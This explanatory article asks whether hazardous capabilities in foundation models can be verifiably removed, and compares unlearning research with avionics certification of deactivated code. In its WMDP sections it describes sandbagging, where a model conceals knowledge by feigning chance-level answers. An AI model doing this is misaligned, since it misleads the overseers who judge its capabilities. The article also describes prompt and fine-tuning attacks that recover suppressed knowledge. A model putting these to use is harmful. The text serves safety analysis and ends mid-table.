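# Can unwanted capabilities in foundation models be verifiably switched off?

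## What it means for a capability to be hidden, switched off or removed

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data so that it can serve many purposes, such as translation, programming and answering questions. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast these models with earlier AI systems, each built for a single objective such as playing a game or forecasting the weather. ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models.

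A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights together hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training with much less computation to adapt the model to a particular use, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or decline certain requests. Fine-tuning usually changes the same weights that pretraining set, so anyone who can fine-tune a model may also be able to undo what earlier fine-tuning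 did.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it may acquire any ability that helps with this, whether or not its developers intended it. Some unwanted capabilities have a visible source in the data. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a model that learns from virology papers and so becomes better at assisting with potentially harmful biology. Other capabilities can't be traced to a particular kind of data. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes a model from the AI developer Anthropic that could break into software far better than its predecessor, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do so. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview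 did so 181 times when the team reran the experiment. The team attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and notes that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

### Capability, suppression and removal

A model has a capability if it can do a type of task well when someone competently tries to get it to. A model that refuses questions about pathogens but answers them when the user rewords them therefore has the capability. Researchers use "elicitation" for any effort to bring out a model's best performance, whether by prompting or by further training.

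A capability is suppressed when the model no longer shows it in ordinary use but the weights still contain what produces it. It is removed when the model no longer contains what produces it, so that getting it back takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Siddiqui and colleagues make the same distinction and judge that many existing methods only suppress a capability, even when the aim is to erase it.

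Unlearning falls between the two. It changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or a certain capability. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should still perform well. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the field, states the goal formally. Let pᵣ be the probabilities that an ideal model, retrained from scratch without the forget set, assigns to possible outputs, and let pᵤ be the probabilities that the model assigns after unlearning. The goal is to minimize D(pᵤ, pᵣ), where D is a chosen measure of distance.

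That definition compares only outputs. Two models can give identical outputs to every prompt and still have different weights, and further training acts on the weights. An unlearned model could therefore reach a distance of zero and still relearn the forgotten material much faster than the ideal model would learn it. Removal in the sense above needs a second comparison, against a reference model, which is a comparable model whose developer left the forget set out of training. Let C be the amount of further training a model needs to reach a fixed level of skill. If C for the unlearned model is close to C for the reference model, the capability is gone. If it is far smaller, some of the capability remained. C for the reference model is always finite, because anyone with the data and computing power can teach a model something new, and no method of removal changes that.

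### A test of hazardous knowledge

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built it with academics and consultants in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. Their paper, *The WMDP Benchmark*, reports 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 are on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the size of the public dataset as 3,668. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

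The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and do not contain it. They cover facts that are precursors to, closely related to or components of what an attacker would need, and the team removed any questions that its experts flagged as sensitive. To check the proxy, the team tested two open models on 122 sensitive biology questions it had kept private. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

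WMDP measures little besides factual knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score need not be dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps needed to build a weapon. They also argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That inference seems sound for a model that nobody has tampered with, but it is much weaker if someone has modified the model to lower its score.

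A model can also answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 46% would look like knowledge of 28% of the material. To limit this, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

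### Three models with the same score

Suppose three models each score 25% on the biology questions. The first learned the material and conceals it, the second learned it and then went through unlearning, and the third never saw it.

The concealing model may get its 25% only because of how the test is scored. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) credited refusals and gibberish with 25%, because no choice could be read from them. Under that rule, a model that refuses every question scores exactly at chance. Li and colleagues instead took whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable, regardless of what it would have written. To score 25% on that measure, the concealing model has to feign ignorance by guessing, since deliberately choosing wrong answers would push its score below chance and reveal the concealment.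 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, as a problem for evaluations that a model can recognise as tests.

Li and colleagues produced a real unlearned model by applying their method, CUT (now better known as RMU), to Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, which by the formula above means it went from knowing about 54% of the answers to about 6%. Blind guessing on 1,520 questions would score within roughly two points of 25% nineteen times in twenty, so 29.3% is slightly above chance, though shortcuts in the questions could account for the difference. The team also ran an automated search for prompts that would force out an answer to one biology question and one security question. The search succeeded in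 fewer than 50 steps on the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

Jang and colleagues broke down one such score from an RMU model. Only 40% of the model's answers were in a readable format, and about 40% of those were correct. The rest automatically received 25%, which brought the overall score to roughly 30%. A score near chance can therefore hide a set of questions on which the model does noticeably better than chance, although Jang and colleagues still concluded that RMU had worked.

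O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on hazardous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, so the models never saw the material. These models performed at chance on the version of the test without visible answer options. They did somewhat better than chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because shortcuts remained in the questions.

Nobody could tell from a score of 25% which of the three models is being tested. The differences appear when someone tries to extract the knowledge. With the concealing model, a reworded prompt may be enough. If not, fine-tuning is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The unlearned model may resist prompts, but Li and colleagues concede that their method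 does not stop someone with the weights from teaching the material back. Later researchers turned this procedure into a test, called a relearning attack. O'Brien and colleagues report that such attacks consistently undo earlier safeguards of this general kind within at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Their own filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the subject.

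Even the filtered model is an imperfect example of a missing capability. It lacked the facts but still had the skill to use them, and it answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

### Who is trying to get it out

Most users of the leading models can only send prompts, either through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider keeps the weights on its own machines and can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and close accounts. For these users, claiming that a capability has been removed amounts to claiming that no prompt will bring it out. Suppressing the capability would work as well as removing it if the suppression held against every possible prompt, because these users cannot reach whatever remains in the weights.

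The difficulty is in testing every possible prompt. Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods with questions rephrased as poems or conversations, translated, or padded with irrelevant text. Most of the methods withstood these changes. One method, ELM, had reduced the model's score to around 30%, but adding Hindi filler text before the question raised it to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Few testers would have thought to try Hindi filler text, and ELM would have passed a test that left it out.

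Other users have the weights themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its filters, retrain it and run it unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For such a model, a claim that a capability has been removed means that retraining the model to regain it would take about as much effort as teaching it to the reference model. The model's responses to prompts are weak evidence for that claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Some users have an intermediate level of access, where the provider lets them fine-tune a model through an API but doesn't give them the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections this way.

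Much of the disagreement in the literature is easier to follow once we know which user each author has in mind. For example, Jang and colleagues, whose attacker can only send prompts and read the results, credit RMU with robust removal of knowledge. Ren and colleagues classify it as suppression because it redirects the model's internal processing and does not set out to erase what the model knows. Both descriptions are fair, but a developer about to publish weights should care mainly about the second. Ren and colleagues also suggest that the law on personal data may demand true removal, while harmful knowledge may need only suppression of the output. This is reasonable for a model behind an API but seems wrong for an open-weight model, because the people the safeguard is meant to stop have the most reason to retrain the model to recover the knowledge.

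Aircraft software may contain deactivated code, which is included on purpose but not meant to run, and certification includes an established way to show that this code cannot run. The question is whether a developer could produce comparable evidence about an unwanted capability in a foundation model, and against which of these users the evidence would hold.

There are four competing views. The most sceptical is that nobody can verify that a capability in a neural network has been switched off, because nobody can trace it to particular weights the way an engineer traces a function to lines of code. A more practical view is that the capability stays in the model, but blocking access to it through refusals, filters and monitoring is enough. Supporters of unlearning believe that a developer can remove a learned capability after training, and can show this by trying to restore it with little effort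 and failing. The fourth view is that developers must act during training, either by keeping the capability out of the model or by confining it to a part they can detach.

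## How avionics certification shows that deactivated code cannot run

The established way of dealing with deactivated code comes from DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote this guidance document. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), dates the first version to 1982 and the previous one, DO-178B, to 1992 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). The committee finished DO-178C in November 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. According to LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, older projects can still use DO-178B, but the FAA recommends DO-178C for new ones.

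The document sets objectives and suggests activities for meeting them. A developer may choose other activities but must then give evidence that they meet the objectives (Pothon, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, 2012). Regulators around the world accept the document as one way to show compliance with their rules, and in the United States it has long been the main way. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) calls DO-178B the primary means of getting FAA approval for airborne software.

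Developers need more evidence when a fault could do more harm. Engineers assess the safety of the whole system and give each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The effects in the table come from Pothon, and the testing requirements come from Hayhurst and colleagues.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
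|---|---|---|
| A | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | A significant loss of safety margin or a significant rise in the crew's workload | Every statement |
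| D | A slight loss of safety margin | The high-level requirements, but no set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | Nothing, since no objectives apply |

### Dead code and deactivated code

Aircraft software can contain code that never runs in service, and DO-178C treats it differently depending on whether developers included it intentionally. *Proposed revision of “6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code”* (Keaton, 2010), a paper for an international committee on weaknesses in programming languages, quotes the definitions from DO-178B. Dead code cannot run in an operational configuration of the aircraft's computer and traces to no requirement. Deactivated code is included by design, and either the developer never intends it to run or it runs only in certain configurations.

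In Keaton's example of dead code, a program sets a variable to 0, then calls one function if the variable is 0 and another if it isn't. The second function can never run. Its presence suggests a mistake, because somebody apparently thought it was necessary. The function may be supposed to run, but an error elsewhere prevents it. If it has no purpose, no requirement describes what it should do, so nobody has tested it or knows how it would behave if it ran. The developer should therefore find out why it is there and remove it.

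DO-178C adds a broader term, extraneous code, for code that traces to no requirement, whether or not it can run. The developer should remove this code too. Pothon describes one exception, which allows extraneous code to stay in the source files if the developer shows that it is absent from the program loaded onto the aircraft and has procedures to keep it out of later releases.

Deactivated code is allowed to stay in a program because someone can explain its purpose. Much of it comes from reuse. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* gives the example of an operating system with functions that a particular mission never calls. Another example is a command that injects memory errors, which engineers add to test how the software handles such errors because they are hard to cause any other way. Removing such code can be costly, and the resulting program differs from the one the engineers tested.

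NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* gives stricter advice than DO-178C. It treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same, recommends removing both where possible, and tells developers to take out test code before release. The advantage of removal is that absent code cannot run. DO-178C lets developers keep the code if they provide evidence, and the evidence required depends on which of two categories the code belongs to.

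If deactivated code should never run in any configuration, the developer must use analysis and testing to show that the design prevents, isolates or eliminates every way it could start by accident. Pothon notes that the developer may then be able to build this code to a lower software level or verify it less thoroughly. The plans must justify this. Any higher-level component that exchanges data with lower-level code also needs protection against bad data.

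If the code runs only in approved configurations, it will run on some aircraft. The developer must therefore set up the configuration that enables it and test it there to the full standard its level requires, even though most aircraft will never use it.

### The evidence a developer has to produce

Suppose a manufacturer sells a cockpit display with an optional terrain overlay, which marks high ground on the map. Every display contains the code for the overlay. A pin in the connector enables the overlay for customers who have bought it, and a maintenance engineer can also enable it through a stored setting. On an aircraft where neither the pin nor the setting enables it, the overlay is deactivated code.

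The evidence starts before anyone writes the code, with the *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification*, which goes to the regulator. In it, the developer states that the display will contain deactivated code and explains how the design will keep that code from running by accident. DO-178B required developers to identify deactivated code during planning. According to Pothon, under DO-178C the plans should also detail how developers will prevent it from running by accident.

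Next, the developer links the overlay to requirements that state what it draws and which pin or setting enables it. The links have to work in both directions so that the developer can check whether the code implements every requirement and whether it contains anything else. Under DO-178C's definition, code counts as deactivated only if it traces to a requirement, so a team that finds a forgotten function late in the project can't keep it simply by calling it deactivated.

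The overlay also needs a protection mechanism, which the developer designs and documents like any other function. Johnson's *Software Development* quotes DO-178B, which requires the design to describe "the means to ensure that the code cannot be enabled in the target computer". In the display, the mechanism checks the pin and the stored setting before any call to the overlay. A cautious designer might have the computer read the pin several times at start-up and leave the overlay off if the readings differ. The mechanism must also keep the deactivated code from harming the rest of the software, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's certification engineers. For example, an overlay that is off should not use processor time that the main display needs.

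Developers can also partition software components, which stops one component from interfering with another. DO-178B called for assurance that partition breaches were "prevented or isolated". The committee later deleted "or isolated" because the phrase seemed to make breaches an acceptable state of the system.

The developer then verifies the mechanism. Some tests use normal inputs to confirm that the overlay appears when the pin or the setting enables it and stays off otherwise. Others, called robustness tests, use abnormal inputs, such as a damaged setting or a pin voltage halfway between on and off. Under DO-178C, robustness tests must also come from requirements. If no requirement covers a damaged setting, the tester has no correct result to compare against, and the team has to add the missing requirement first.

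These tests show that the check works, but the overlay might still start by a route that avoids it. The developer therefore looks for other routes, such as a direct call from elsewhere in the program. Keaton describes a less obvious route in languages that allow several functions to share a name. The language's rules select the best match for each call, which may be a function that the programmer believed was unused. Hardware errors could also start the overlay. DO-178C added a definition of single event upsets, which are random changes to individual bits of data. If the display stored its setting as a single bit, one such change could turn the overlay on. The designer could guard against this by storing the setting as a longer code that a single changed bit would make invalid.

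Finally, the developer accounts for every part of the program that the tests did not run. A developer can't claim to have identified all the deactivated code without checking for code that nobody declared.

Most of these duties already existed in DO-178B, but they were scattered. That version dealt with deactivated code mainly under integration, when the developer assembles the finished program, and under the analysis of test coverage. It required the design documents to describe the protection mechanism but gave no guidance on how to design one. DO-178C put the guidance under design and spelled out the two categories. It also corrected a misunderstanding among some developers who, the FAA reports, had applied the standard only to the mechanism and not to the deactivated code behind it. The FAA rated the change to the text as large but expected it to have a limited effect on its engineers'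 reviews, because most of the material consolidated what was already in DO-178B. Pothon likewise writes that the committee wanted to update the document "without raising the bar".

### Finding code that no requirement describes

A test based on a requirement checks whether the software does what the requirement specifies. Such tests don't check for functions that no requirement describes, so a program can pass all of them and still contain an unintended function.

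*Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), a Boeing study for the FAA, represents the requirements and the finished program as two overlapping shapes. Requirements outside the overlap are functions that the programmers failed to build, and checking the tests against the requirements will generally reveal them. Parts of the program outside the overlap are functions that nobody specified. That check will generally miss these, but structural coverage analysis will generally find them.

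Structural coverage measures how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. The developer runs the tests written from the requirements while a tool records which parts of the code they execute. Most tools do this by adding small probes to the program. Because the probes change the program, the developer also has to show that the probes have not hidden or introduced an error, usually by rerunning the tests without them and comparing the results.

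Hayhurst and colleagues list four possible reasons why a piece of code did not run, and each has its own remedy:

- The tests were incomplete, so the developer adds the missing ones.
- The requirements were incomplete, so the developer corrects them and then writes tests for the new requirements.
- The code is dead, so the developer removes it.
- The code is deactivated, so the developer produces the evidence for its category.

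In the display example, tests on a unit with neither the pin nor the setting would leave the whole overlay unexecuted. The developer knows why, and tests the overlay on a unit with the option enabled. Suppose the coverage tool then reports that a routine for drawing a calibration grid still has not run, and nobody can find a requirement for it. The requirements-based tests all passed and did not reveal the routine. Coverage analysis found it because it was a separate piece of code that no wanted function used. The method depends on that separation, so it reveals little about a neural network, where almost every input passes through much the same arithmetic.

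Under DO-178C, only tests that trace to requirements count towards structural coverage, so the developer can't fix the problem by reading the code for the grid and writing a test that runs it. The expected result in such a test tends to be whatever the code already does, so the test could pass even if the code is wrong.

### Three tests for the display option

The strictest measure of structural coverage that DO-178C uses is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a simple statement that is either true or false, such as "the pin is set". A decision combines one or more conditions into a single true or false result. MC/DC requires tests that produce both true and false outcomes for every condition and every decision, and that show that each condition can change the result of its decision by itself. The tests must also use every entry and exit point of the program.

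Let A mean that the pin is set and B mean that the stored setting is on. The display turns the overlay on if (A or B) is true. Three tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: pin set | B: setting on | Expected overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | On |
| 2 | False | True | On |
| 3 | False | False | Off |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the pin, and the overlay changes between them, so the pin has an effect of its own. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the setting. Test 3 is also direct evidence about deactivation, because the overlay stays off when neither condition is true.

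Weaker measures would miss some simple mistakes. Decision coverage needs only one true and one false result, so tests 1 and 3 would satisfy it. If the programmer had forgotten the stored setting and written just A, both tests would still pass. A slightly stronger measure also requires each condition to be true at least once and false at least once. One test where A and B are both true and another where both are false would satisfy it, but those tests would pass even if the programmer had written "and" instead of "or".

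MC/DC has a gap here as well, because none of the three tests has both conditions true. If the programmer had written an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one condition is true, all three tests would pass, but the overlay would disappear on an aircraft with both the pin and the setting. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that only a test with both conditions true can distinguish the two operators.

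Testing every combination would close this gap, but the number of tests grows too quickly. A decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1 tests. With 36 inputs, that is about 69 billion tests compared with 37. At 100 tests a second, the full set would take almost 22 years. Decisions this large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that about 81% of the logical expressions in five level A systems from 1995 had a single condition, and two expressions had 36 or more.

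Coverage measures how much of the program the tests reached, not whether the software is correct. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, notes that tests could execute 100% of the code and all fail. The developer still has to compare each result with the requirement.

### Code that the compiler adds

A compiler translates programmers' source code into the machine instructions that the aircraft's computer runs, and it can add instructions that no programmer wrote. Rapita Systems gives the example of a check that a program is not reading past the end of a list. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every statement of complex source code might cover 75% or less of the resulting machine instructions.

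For level A software, the developer therefore has to find any added code that does not trace directly to the source and verify that it is correct. One approach is to compile samples of every kind of statement the programmers may use, with the same compiler options, and study the output. The results carry over to later projects that use the same compiler, options and kinds of statement. The other approach is to examine the machine code of the actual product. This takes less work the first time, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the source code or the compiler options change.

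DO-178B included this duty but did not list it as an objective, and developers often misunderstood it. DO-178C lists it as an objective and extends it from compilers to the other tools that help produce the final program. DO-178C does not specify how to verify the added code. Rapita Systems suggests writing requirements for this code and testing it like the rest of the software.

### An unused function that ran

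A trading failure at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, shows what can happen when a company leaves an old function in place without this kind of evidence. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. Its software was not certified avionics software, so the case doesn't show how well DO-178C works in practice.

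Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but did not remove. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a stored yes-or-no value) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. The flag started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

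The programme opened on August 1. The eighth server received 212 customer orders with the flag set, and Power Peg kept sending orders to the market because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013).

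Knight could have caught the mistake before the market opened, when one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Later, while trying to stop the losses, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because those servers still had Power Peg and the flag now started it there too.

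Power Peg could still run (the SEC describes it as "present and callable"), so it was not dead code. It had no remaining purpose, so under DO-178C Knight would probably have had to treat it as extraneous code and remove it. To keep it as deactivated code, Knight would have needed a requirement for the function and a reliable way to keep it off. A flag was poor protection because another programmer could reuse it. Retesting after the 2005 change would probably also have revealed the broken counter.

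### How far the evidence goes

Following DO-178C does not mathematically prove that deactivated code cannot run. Holloway and Graydon analyse the document as an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to support a conclusion about a system, such as that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The argument should give people justified confidence in that conclusion, which is a practical engineering standard short of certainty.

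Holloway and Graydon also found weak points in the argument. The document often leaves it unclear why a piece of evidence supports a particular conclusion. It also relies on a separate safety assessment and on the system's requirements. If the display's requirements enabled the overlay on the wrong aircraft, the software could meet all of them and still do the wrong thing.

The evidence also doesn't give a probability that the protection will fail. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that the statistical methods engineers use for physical devices don't work for software, and that nobody had found an objective way to measure software quality by testing. They see this as one reason engineers rely on structural coverage. Experience in service can help, but only for the parts that ran. Under DO-178C, developers who rely on a product's service history should consider whether any code was deactivated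 during that time. Ten years of safe flights without the overlay running would provide little evidence of what it would do if it started.

Developers can provide some of the evidence through formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for analysing software and are covered by a supplement to DO-178C. For example, a developer might prove that every route to the overlay passes through the check on the pin and the setting. The proof would be stronger evidence than a set of tests, but it would hold only for the program analysed and under the proof's assumptions, including any about the hardware.

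Engineers can do all of this because they can read the program. They can point to the lines that draw the overlay, find the calls to those lines and check the condition that guards the calls. Their findings hold only while the program stays the same, so if someone changes it, the developer has to work out what the change affects and verify those parts again. Knight did not do this when it moved the counter.

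The evidence also concerns accidents, not attacks. Keaton warns that unused code may give an intruder something to jump to. An attacker who gains control of a running program could send it straight to the unused instructions, bypassing the check. It is even easier for an attacker who can replace the program, because they can delete the check. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that kind of access.

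## The view that neural networks cannot supply this evidence

Some safety engineers hold that a foundation model cannot meet the avionics standard even when nobody attacks it, and that nobody should use one where that standard applies. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the policy research organisation AI Now Institute, explain the reasoning for this view in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They write about military uses such as intelligence analysis and target selection, and mention aviation only as an example. They conclude that foundation models must meet the same standards as any other safety-critical system, and that many AI systems would count as unsafe for military use under established engineering principles.

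### What a safety claim needs

In their account, a safety claim needs a defined use, a risk threshold and verification against requirements.

Engineers judge whether a system is safe for a particular job in a particular environment. Aviation regulators, for instance, approve a specific vehicle design against the airworthiness requirements that apply to it, and have no test for vehicles in general. Foundation model developers usually have no single job in mind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that training for general tasks also adds ways to fail, which engineers then have to address.

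A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. The idea goes back to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered equivalent to the risks people accept in everyday life. Starr thought engineers should calculate the risks and society's decision-makers should choose which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now do both, and do so vaguely. They cite claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", which include no number or definition. Engineers in other fields use safety integrity levels, the strictest of which allows a protective function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times that it is needed. At that level, a model asked a million times for help with a weapon could give between 10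 and 100 useful answers.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specified safety requirements. General capability tests can't do this because they aren't derived from those requirements. An engineer can learn little about a model's fitness for military command from its score on puzzles, for example. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar objection to red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that produce harmful outputs and developers then adjust the safeguards. The nearest equivalent in engineering is boundary testing, where testers try inputs at the edge of what the system should handle. They can find that edge only if someone has specified what the system is for.

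The WMDP scores have the same weakness. When unlearning lowered one model's biology score to near chance, nobody had specified who would use the model, what score would be low enough, or which requirement the questions tested.

Demanding a failure rate holds AI to a stricter standard than regulators apply to aircraft software, since DO-178C doesn't produce one either. Demanding a stated requirement is fairer, and a developer could write one such as "The model shall not give any user of the public API a working method for making any agent on this list." Khlaaf and Myers West don't attempt this, because they treat misuse as a different matter from safety in the engineering sense. Verifying such a requirement is harder than writing it, because the methods that verify it for code depend on features that a neural network doesn't have.

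### Why full coverage shows nothing

Coverage analysis exposed the calibration grid in the cockpit display because the grid's code did not run during the tests. Nothing similar happens in a dense network, where every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In one common design, it passes on the total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A programmer can write all this in a few lines of code, which the computer runs for every unit.

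A single input therefore executes every statement. The on-off decision has only one condition, so an input that turns some units on and leaves others off can also satisfy MC/DC. In a simple implementation, a model with billions of weights could reach the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C on a one-word prompt. Almost every weight would have been used to compute the answer, and the developer would have no unexecuted code to explain.

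A single unit shows what this misses. Let a, b and c each be 1 if some feature is present in the input and 0 if it isn't, and let the unit output max(0, a + b + 2c − 1). Suppose we require the unit to turn on only when c = 1.

| Test | a | b | c | Output | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) | Off |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) | Off |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (off) | Off |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (on) | On |
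| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (on) | Off |

A developer who stopped after test 4 would have seen every test pass. The unit would have been on in some tests and off in others, and each weight would have affected the total in at least one test. But the unit also turns on when a and b occur together, which is not in the requirements. This unwanted function has no code or weights of its own. The developer could remove it here by setting the weights on a and b to 0, but in a trained network those weights would usually have a useful function too.

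Engineers could instead treat each unit as a branch in a program and count the combinations. This is more informative, but n on-off units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses a very small network as its example. The network takes a runway image reduced to 8 by 16 pixels and has inner layers of 16, 8 and 8 units. If these are on-off units, they allow up to 2³² patterns, or about 4.3 billion. The 205,723 images for training and testing could have produced at most 0.005% of them.

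Some of those patterns are probably impossible. But a language model with 7 billion weights has hundreds of thousands of inner units, and the computer recalculates them for every token. Even checking every pattern would not reveal an unintended function, because nobody has specified which patterns belong to which requirement.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, explains why the usual method of deriving requirements fails for trained networks. Engineers normally derive requirements for the aircraft, then for each system, then for each component, and they can justify every step. At the last step, the designer of a trained network cannot derive its detailed behaviour from the level above. The FAA's example is a large network whose thousands of weights "cannot be traced to higher level requirements". Treating such weights as extraneous code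 under DO-178C would mean deleting the whole network.

Mixture-of-experts models look more promising because they do leave parts of the network idle. Some layers of such a model contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A developer could record which experts ran during testing and investigate any that never did. But in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router learns its choices in training, and no requirement describes them. Engineers designed and tested the check in front of the cockpit display's overlay, whereas nobody assigned chemistry to one expert and poetry to another. The number of possible routes also grows quickly with the number of layers. If each of 32 layers picks 2 experts out of 8, a token can take any of about 2 × 10⁴⁶ routes.

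### Arguing that the unwanted part does no harm

Since the usual evidence isn't available, engineers at NASA, the FAA and aviation companies have been working on a more abstract standard called the Overarching Properties. Paul and colleagues report that the two agencies are considering it as a basis for approving software that existing standards can't handle. A product has to have three properties:

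- Intent: the specified behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from the product.
- Correctness: the product does what the specification requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity is the closest match in aviation to the question of a switched-off capability. A dangerous skill that a model picked up in pretraining is part of the product, but no specification requires it. The match isn't exact, because a developer who keeps code that should never run has to show that the design stops it from running, while innocuity lets the unwanted part run as long as it does no unacceptable harm. That suits a neural network, where nearly everything runs, but somebody still has to set the threshold for unacceptable harm. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge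 for AI.

Paul and colleagues, of GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, tried to build an innocuity argument for a neural network in a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. The FAA published their study in July 2026, but it isn't FAA policy. The team assumed level A because a failure of the system could be catastrophic. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate unit containing an input filter and a trained network. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. The flight management system uses the three pairs of estimates to decide on a correction and sends commands to the autopilot.

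The team argued from the harm the component could cause instead of looking for unwanted parts of the network, since engineers can't always identify such parts or trace them to requirements. The engineer first lists every way the component could contribute to unacceptable harm, including an ordinary wrong answer on a new image. The engineer then writes a requirement to deal with each item, either for the component or for the systems that use its output. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

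The logic is sound, but it depends on a complete list, and Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for real-world systems of this kind. Their main safeguard also has a gap. The flight management system must announce a failure if the three sets of estimates all disagree for 10 cycles in a row, but if the three networks learned from the same images, they could all make the same mistake and agree with each other. The network in the study was worst at night, when its average squared error was four to six times as large as in other conditions. Paul and colleagues describe the use of three units as a simple example and note that other safeguards are possible.

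The argument also needs several assumptions, which suit a runway much better than a chatbot.

| Assumption | Runway system | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
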